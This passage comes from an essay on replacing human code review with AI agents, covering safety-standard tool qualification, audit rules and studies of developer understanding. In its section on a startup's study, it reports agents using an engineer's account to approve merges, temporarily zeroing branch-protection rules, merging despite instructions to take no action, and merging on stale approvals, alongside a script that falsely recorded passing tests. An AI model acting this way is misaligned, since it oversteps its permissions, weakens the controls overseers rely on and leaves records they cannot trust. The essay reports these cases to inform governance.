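| TQL-5 | A statement of what the user needs from the tool, tests in the setting where the team will use it, and an analysis of its known problems |
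| TQL-4 | Detailed requirements for the tool, and tests that cover them |
| TQL-3 | Checks of the tool's design and source code, and tests that run every statement |
| TQL-2 | Tests that cover every outcome of every decision, and independence for 16 objectives |
| TQL-1 | MC/DC of the tool's own code, and independence for 11 more objectives |

At TQL-5, a team can treat the tool as a black box and needs no evidence about how its vendor built it.

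The difference between criteria 2 and 3 matters most for replacing human review. If a program checks that code follows the team's coding rules, and the team stops checking those rules by hand, criterion 3 applies. If the team also stops some other activity because of the tool's result, criterion 2 applies. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains that criterion 2 calls for extra caution because DO-178C relies on several successive filters to catch errors, and the team is claiming that one of them is no longer needed. A company that stops reading changes because they passed their tests is making a similar claim.

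Pothon also describes how a team can support such a claim with experience. The team first qualifies the tool for its narrow purpose and keeps doing the other checks. If the team's records show that some of those checks never find errors, it can propose dropping them. An ordinary software team could do the same by recording what reviewers find in each kind of change after all the automated checks have passed.

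### Code generators whose output needs less review

SCADE KCG is the best-known precedent for skipping review of machine-written code. Engineers draw an aircraft's control logic as a diagram, and KCG turns it into C or Ada code by fixed rules. Because that code becomes part of the aircraft software, a team building level A software needs KCG to be qualified at TQL-1 if nobody will check the code against the diagram.

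According to Pothon, a team that uses a qualified code generator can in principle stop checking all six objectives for reviewing and analysing source code, including whether the code follows its detailed requirements, the intended architecture and the coding standards. The team still has to confirm that the generator processed every input file and analyse some properties of the finished code, such as the longest time it can take to run.

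Qualifying the generator shows that the code matches the diagram, but people still have to check the diagram against the requirements. The generator moves their work from the code to a description that engineers can read more easily, as a formal specification does for some programs.

A team can test the generated code against either the diagram's detailed requirements or the broader requirements that the diagram implements. It can also rely on tests of the generator, run once during qualification on a representative set of diagrams, if it can show that these are equivalent to testing each new program.

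### Could a coding agent earn the same credit?

A coding agent also writes code that becomes part of the product, so criterion 1 would apply if nobody verified its output. Even for level D software, the agent would need TQL-4, which calls for detailed requirements and tests that cover them. For a code generator, those requirements include every rule for turning a diagram into code. Nobody can write out all such rules for a language model, which responds to ordinary English and may write different code each time.

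The higher levels fit even less well. Measuring MC/DC on the program that runs a language model would reveal little about the code the model writes, because most of the model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than from decisions in the program's source code. Developers would also have to decide which tests to repeat after any update to the model. Under the current rules, a coding agent therefore can't realistically earn the credit that KCG has.

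The Forum for Aeronautical Software says that a tool needs no qualification if its output is verified independently. An agent can therefore write aircraft software without being qualified, but the assurance must then come from whatever checks its code. Those checks can include qualified tools, many of which would need only TQL-5, the least demanding tool qualification level.

Pothon summarises what a team has to consider when a qualified tool checks an unqualified one's output:

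- **Coverage.** The checking tool may satisfy only some of the objectives for the code. A coding-standard checker doesn't show that the code meets its requirements.
- **Conditions of use.** The team has to set up and configure the tool in the way its qualification assumed.
- **Common causes.** A single mistake must not affect both tools. Separate development teams or different technical approaches reduce this risk, while shared libraries increase it.
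- **Protection.** The unqualified tool must not interfere with the one that checks it.

An agent that can edit the continuous-integration files fails the last condition. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent is clearly vulnerable to common-cause failures, since the same flaw in the model can lead the agent to make an error and the reviewer to miss it.

Qualifying an AI reviewer at TQL-5 requires no evidence about how the tool works inside, but the team must state what it needs from the tool and show that the tool provides it. If the team needs the tool to find every departure from the requirements, the AI reviewers in the tests on known bugs would fail, since the best of them found 72% of the bugs. A team could still use one as an extra filter, without dropping any required check because of it.

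### Cars, industrial equipment and medical devices

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, reaches a similar result by asking two questions about each tool. Tool impact is whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. Tool error detection is how likely the team is to prevent or notice such an error. Together they determine a tool confidence level:

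| Could the tool cause or miss an error? | Confidence that the team would prevent or detect it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A coding agent could be classified as TCL1 if the later checks were good enough, but the team can't count human review among those checks and then drop it. For tools at TCL3 in the most safety-critical systems, the standard particularly recommends validating the tool or developing it under a safety standard, and an agent would have trouble with either.

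ISO 26262 also requires "confirmation measures", which include reviews of key safety documents, audits of the process and an assessment of whether the product is safe. As the risk rises, these must be done by a different person, then a different team, then a separate department or organisation. They don't amount to line-by-line review. For the code itself, the standard highly recommends inspection for all but the lowest of its four safety levels, along with static analysis. A team that does something else has to justify it.

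IEC 61508, a general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts software tools by whether they can contribute to the code that runs, can only fail to reveal a fault, or can do neither. A coding agent belongs in the first group, which has the strictest requirements. IEC 62304, for medical-device software, divides software into three classes by the harm it could cause. In the two higher classes, manufacturers must set acceptance criteria for each unit of code and verify that the unit meets them, but they have some choice in how they verify it.

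### Why auditors want a second person

Safety standards mainly address faults, while audit rules also guard against one person making a harmful or fraudulent change. The usual protection is separation of duties, which divides a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. Tests can't provide this protection, because a programmer can write code that diverts refunds to their own bank card and still passes every test.

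The rules vary in how directly they require human review:

- **Financial controls.** The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes companies listed in the United States assess their controls over financial reporting. It doesn't mention code review, but auditors commonly check that one person can't both change a financial system and release the change.
- **Payment cards.** PCI DSS, the security standard for organisations that handle card data, requires a review of their own software before release. The review can be automated. If it is manual, the reviewer must be someone other than the author who knows about secure coding, and management must approve the result.
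- **Service providers.** SOC 2 is an audit of how a company protects its customers' data. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, notes that it expects companies to authorise, test and approve changes but does not prescribe review by two people.
- **Software supply chains.** SLSA is a framework for preventing tampering with software. A draft of its rules for source code, which Manji also cites, calls for two trusted persons to agree to each change to a protected branch.

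A company can meet some audit rules without anyone reading the code. But if it tells an auditor that a second person approves every change, its records must show those approvals.

### Approvals that agents gave through a person's account

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software and is preparing for a SOC 2 audit. The study covers 786 pull requests that the three-person engineering team merged between July and October 2026. Manji links 657 of them to agents, 229 through explicit markers and the rest by inference. The agents had no GitHub accounts, so they used the engineers' accounts.

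From 3 October, GitHub required every merge into the main branch to pass the required tests and have approval from an account other than the author's. Manji checked the records independently and found that all 263 merges in the following two weeks, not counting those by an automated tool that updates libraries, met both conditions. But in 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production, the company's live system.

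The team intended the process to work this way. One agent reviewed an engineer's change, confirmed that the tests had passed and submitted the approval as Manji. Manji had sometimes made the decision and sometimes left it to the agent. Nobody recorded which, so an auditor can't tell from the 71 approvals whether a person made the decision.

An engineer approved each of the other 192 merges, but that doesn't mean anyone read every line of them either. One engineer had agents read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The two engineers rated how far they had read and understood every changed line at 3 and 4 out of five.

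Agents using Manji's account could also change the rules. Before enforcement became continuous in October, one script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Agents made every such change that Manji found in their saved session records. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests.

Failures also occurred where the controls were not enforced. On 1 October, with enforcement switched off, a merge script checked the wrong status and recorded four changes as having passed their tests when they hadn't. Two weeks later, an agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. Six of those merges relied on approvals of earlier versions, and their tests had not started. The combined change received a new approval and passed its tests before it reached the main branch.

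The study covers one small company, so it can't show how common the practice is. Its author directed the agents and managed the engineers who answered the questions, and no auditor had assessed the evidence. Still, the problem could arise wherever agents act through people's accounts.

Manji's main remedy is to give agents their own accounts and count only approvals from a list of people. Agents could still review and merge changes, but only people could alter the protection rules. The company had not done this three days after the study ended. Separate accounts would show who approved a change but not how carefully they looked at it, so Manji also recommends that teams state what an approval means. For the engineer who worked with review agents, approving a change meant checking the agents' findings and accepting the change, not reading every line.

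## Which functions of review need a person?

The agent that approved changes under Manji's name may have judged some of them as well as Manji would have, but Manji still recommends counting only people's approvals. People can keep a function of review for reasons unrelated to how well machines read code, and the reason affects how long they are likely to keep it.

### Ability, information and standing

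A machine may lack the ability to do the job. An AI reviewer could have both the refund code and the written task and still miss `days < 30`. That ability can change with each new model, as it did between the two versions of Claude Opus that Yang and colleagues tested.

The machine may also lack information. If only the shop's manager knows the real refund policy, a better model won't help. The shop has to write the policy down, give the agent access to it or let the agent ask the manager.

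A machine with the ability and information to make a decision may still lack standing, meaning the right to decide for other people and the capacity to answer for the result. An agent might correctly predict that a 30-day window would attract enough customers to pay for itself, but the business would still have to decide whether it wanted one. Standing changes only when people change who may decide, as administrators do when they let GitHub's AI reviewer count toward the required approvals.

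One party can make a decision while another is accountable for it. The shop could let an agent settle any refund under €20. If the agent paid the wrong people, the shop would bear the loss, because the agent has no money, job or licence to lose.

| Function | Best automated substitute | What remains for people | Why it remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling intent | An agent that compares the task with policies and past decisions, and asks about conflicts | Saying what the business wants | Information, then standing |
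| Choosing between designs | AI review against recorded decisions, and tests for fixed rules | Weighing plans that nobody has recorded, and committing money or other teams' time | Ability and information, plus standing for costly commitments |
| Teaching and sharing knowledge | Explanations and guided tours of the code | Learning, and passing on what nobody has written down | Ability and information |
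| Understanding the system well enough to operate it | Monitoring, and agents that diagnose and repair failures | Handling failures that defeat the agents, and choosing what to shut down in an emergency | All three |
| Accepting risk | Risk scores, tests and gradual releases | Deciding how much harm is acceptable | Mostly standing |
| Bearing responsibility | A record of who or what took each step | Answering to customers, colleagues and courts | Standing |

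Learning is the function of review that is hardest to delegate to software. An agent might explain a company's refund code perfectly, but it can't understand the code for a manager. How much people need to learn depends on what they will still have to decide or repair.

### Can a team write down everything it knows?

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called the program's theory. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to adapt the program to a new demand. Naur thought that no document could fully convey this understanding, which suggests that a team could not replace it just by keeping better records.

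His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers had written and a second group wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated code and extensive written discussions of the design, and it sent its proposals to the original group for review. In several major cases, the second group had overlooked features that the documentation discussed at length and had instead proposed patches that would have ruined the design's simplicity. The original programmers spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but a mass of additions had made it ineffective.

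The agent's second card-refund routine is a small version of the same mistake. Naur's example supports review by people who know a design well, but those people reviewed design proposals before there was a finished change to read.

Naur also argued that fitting a new demand into a program requires seeing which existing feature it resembles, and that these resemblances can't be reduced to rules any more than resemblances between faces or tunes can. This objection is weaker against language models, which learn resemblances from examples. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a program's theory from documentation alone, yet agents now fix bugs in programs they know only from the text, so a good deal of maintenance evidently doesn't need the full theory. The compiler case is only an anecdote, but it is still a warning that capable readers can miss the point of a design even with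 thorough records.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program keeps running. This shows when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Software that an agent wrote and nobody ever understood would be dead by this definition from the start. Naur advised throwing a dead program away and letting a new team solve the problem afresh. This takes much less work with agents, but someone still has to know what the old program was for and which of its oddities customers depend on.

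### Houck and Laycock on when people should learn

In August 2026, Brian Houck of DX warned that teams could lose this understanding by automating review. He argues that junior developers learn from review how experienced colleagues reason, and that one engineer's mental model of the system gradually becomes the team's. A team might make a series of sensible decisions to automate review of individual low-risk changes, and notice what it has lost only during an outage or a redesign.

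Houck would give routine checks to AI and keep people for judgement and discussion, rather than have them read everything. He also admits that many teams reviewed badly before AI. He cites a 2016 Microsoft study in which only 26% of developers said they always wrote a detailed description of the code under review.

Laycock replied in September with *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*. She shares the worry about lost understanding but asks why a team should wait for a finished change before it starts teaching and discussing. She would have people compare solutions before anyone builds one, and pair junior developers with senior ones while the senior ones are still thinking. Teams would design together and turn the important constraints into automated tests.

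Laycock would then reserve human review for exceptions, such as fundamental changes to the architecture, sensitive security boundaries, changes that could do widespread damage, unfamiliar parts of critical systems, and anything the team isn't confident about. She wants engineers to "understand systems, not diffs".

The design stage is a better time to review large decisions. A colleague who hears about the refund feature then can mention the existing card-refund routine before the agent writes another. But the agent keeps making design choices after the meeting. If nobody there mentioned the card company, the agent might still write a second routine, and no one would know to make an exception and review the change.

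Compulsory review is also easier to enforce than design sessions, because a team can block a merge until someone approves it. A busy team can skip its design sessions, so a team that follows Laycock's advice has to reserve time for them, or it may end up with neither the sessions nor review.

### Does review spread knowledge?

Developers say that code review spreads knowledge, but there is little direct evidence. *The Capability of Code Review as a Communication Network* (Dorner and Mendez, 2025) simulated how far information could travel through four weeks of real review discussions under the best possible conditions. The best-connected participants could reach 85% of the others at both Spotify and Trivago, and 71% at Microsoft. The median participant at Microsoft could reach only 30%. These figures are upper limits, and the simulation didn't measure whether anyone learned anything.

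*Knowledge Transfer in Modern Code Review* (Caulo, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the records of 728 GitHub developers and 32,062 reviewed pull requests to test whether review teaches developers. If it does, their later work should need fewer comments, merge more often and get through review faster, but the study found no such benefit.

The study cautions that its measures may be flawed, since developers who improve may take on harder changes, which would hide their progress. It also covered what code authors learned about writing code in general, while Houck is at least as concerned with what a whole team knows about its own system.

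Laycock's preference for pairing has some support. *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 students on the same programming task, with six pairs working without AI and seven people working alone with GitHub Copilot. The pairs averaged 35 attempts per session to fill a gap in someone's knowledge, and the Copilot users averaged 18. Copilot users were also more than twice as likely to end such an attempt by accepting an answer on trust, without fully understanding it.

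That version of Copilot mainly offered suggestions, so people rarely asked it quick questions as they would with a current agent. The pairs lost track of what they were discussing in an eighth of the episodes. The study didn't compare pairing with code review, so it can't settle the argument between Houck and Laycock. Pairing takes more working hours than programming alone, as Welter and colleagues note, and a team has to weigh the extra hours against those it saves on review.

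### How well do people understand code that AI wrote?

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a language model. For a third task, they read only the description. They then searched all three pieces of code for errors the researchers had planted. The times below are estimates that adjust for differences such as experience.

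| Code | Planted errors found | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with a language model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Using the model saved about ten minutes of programming per task, and the later search for errors took only half a minute longer, so the lost understanding added little time on programs this small. But a developer who merges an agent's change unread is closer to the last row, because they know the task but have never seen the code. They would take more than twice as long to find each error as someone who had worked on the code with a model. The search also took place in the same session as the programming, so it is weak evidence of what people would remember months later.

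People seem to remember AI-written code poorly. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had programmed without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used AI. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

Reviewing an agent's edits doesn't fully make up for this. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files, showed them each diff to accept or reject, and summarised its work. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent's users produced more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When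 everyone then had to add features without the agent, its users did little better than the others, despite starting from more accurate code.

This counts against Houck's view, because people understood less from reading diffs than from writing code. But it doesn't support giving up reading either, because agent users who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less than those who didn't. *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and Haque, 2025) found something similar among students using Copilot. After writing code, the students who understood it better went back to look at it 4.7 times as often as the rest. In both studies, stronger programmers may have been more careful, so these habits may not have produced the understanding.

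Monperrus expects agents to replace some of this learning by explaining changes when they merge, though he accepts that teams would also need pairing and mentorship to pass on tacit knowledge. Explanations may help less than he hopes. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who had AI help understanding code did no better on questions about it. They also reacted 11% more slowly to a side task, a sign of greater mental effort that they didn't notice. The paper concludes only that it found no evidence of a benefit, not that AI explanations are useless.

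A more promising approach is to have people do the explaining. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool for making guided tours of a codebase. AI suggests stops and flags those that may be out of date, while people decide what matters, check how the parts relate and write the story that connects them. Storey deliberately leaves this work to people because working out an explanation is how they come to understand the system.

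Nobody needs to understand a whole codebase. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out that large systems have always depended on knowledge spread across a team. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. A team can therefore reduce the debt by learning more or by changing the work so that it requires less understanding.

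If the shop's website starts paying refunds twice in the middle of the night, someone has to know how to switch refunds off, what else will stop working, and how to find the customers who were overpaid. They don't need to remember how the search page builds its query. The shop could test whether it understands enough by asking someone who didn't request the feature to do all this in a practice run. The manager would learn more from that than from a record of who approved the diff.

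### Who accepts the risk?

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) writes that every change needs some review, which an agent can often do, and a person who is responsible for the decision to ship it. He no longer advises people to review every line of generated code, as he did two years earlier. Osmani helps build a coding tool and says he isn't neutral.

He expects some teams to stop reading code sooner than others, depending on how hard it is to check unread code and to undo a failure the checks miss. Both are easy for a new label on a button. For the refund feature, tests can check the payments fairly easily, but the shop may struggle to recover money sent to the wrong people. If the unsafe search reveals customers' records, nobody can make them private again.

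Machines can help estimate these costs, but they can't decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on whose money and data are at stake and who has agreed to expose them. RADAR ranks Meta's changes by risk, but people chose the cut-off. A developer at the shop may also lack the authority to make that choice. The shop could let developers ship changes that put up to €1,000 a day at risk and require the finance manager's agreement above that. It could also cap daily refunds, so that a coding mistake can't cost more than the manager accepted.

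Owning a decision takes time, even without reading the code. Osmani reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Whoever approves a merge decides how closely to look, and someone who approves many more merges will probably think less about each one. Monperrus's warning about rubber stamps applies to owners as well as readers. Owners could avoid some of this by setting limits once for a whole class of changes, then considering individually only the changes that fall outside them.

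### What does approval mean if the approver hasn't read the change?

In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a developer who glances at an AI-written diff and approves it. The code contains a division by zero, so the program fails during enrolment and a student can't enrol. The model wrote the faulty expression, but to decide who is responsible, Camargo would also examine the review, the release process, the software that directs the model and the organisation that runs the service.

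Experienced developers disagree about what taking responsibility for code requires. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes several of them. Ronacher treats every line as his own responsibility and still reviews it. Willison thinks developers must deliver code that works and include proof that it does, a standard someone could meet without reading every line. Another developer no longer reads much code.

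Replacing a colleague with an AI reviewer changes who is responsible for code quality. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described this responsibility as partly collective when colleagues reviewed their code. When a language model reviewed it, the responsibility fell on the individual engineer, who had to decide which comments to trust. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) similarly suggests that automation may redistribute accountability without removing it, since people have to "review the AI review".

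The law may not handle code that no person has reviewed well. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (February 2026) examines StrongDM's rule that people must not review code, and argues that existing legal frameworks assume somebody looked at the work. If StrongDM's security software failed because of an error that no human had seen, it is unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the company that sold the product would be liable.

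The analysis identifies two further gaps. A vendor could truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it, but the customer would have no accepted standard for judging whether that was good enough. The contract would also probably contain the same disclaimers that vendors used when people reviewed the code. The analysis cites no court ruling on unreviewed AI code, so these gaps are open questions, not evidence that companies would escape liability. According to the analysis, the greatest concern is that after a failure, nobody may know what went wrong or how to fix it.

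One developer told DX that "my approval puts my name on it", but the name is of little use if the approver can't explain the decision or didn't have the power to refuse. Someone who hasn't read a change can still know what it is for, which checks ran, what those checks don't cover, how much harm a mistake could do and how to reverse the change. An honest approver would state which of these they had confirmed.

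For the refund feature, the approver might write: "Finance confirmed the 14-day window. In tests, the code rejected attempts to refund another customer's order. Refunds are capped at €1,000 a day, and I have tried the switch that turns them off. I have not read the code." The finance manager, an auditor or the developer on call could see what that approval covered.
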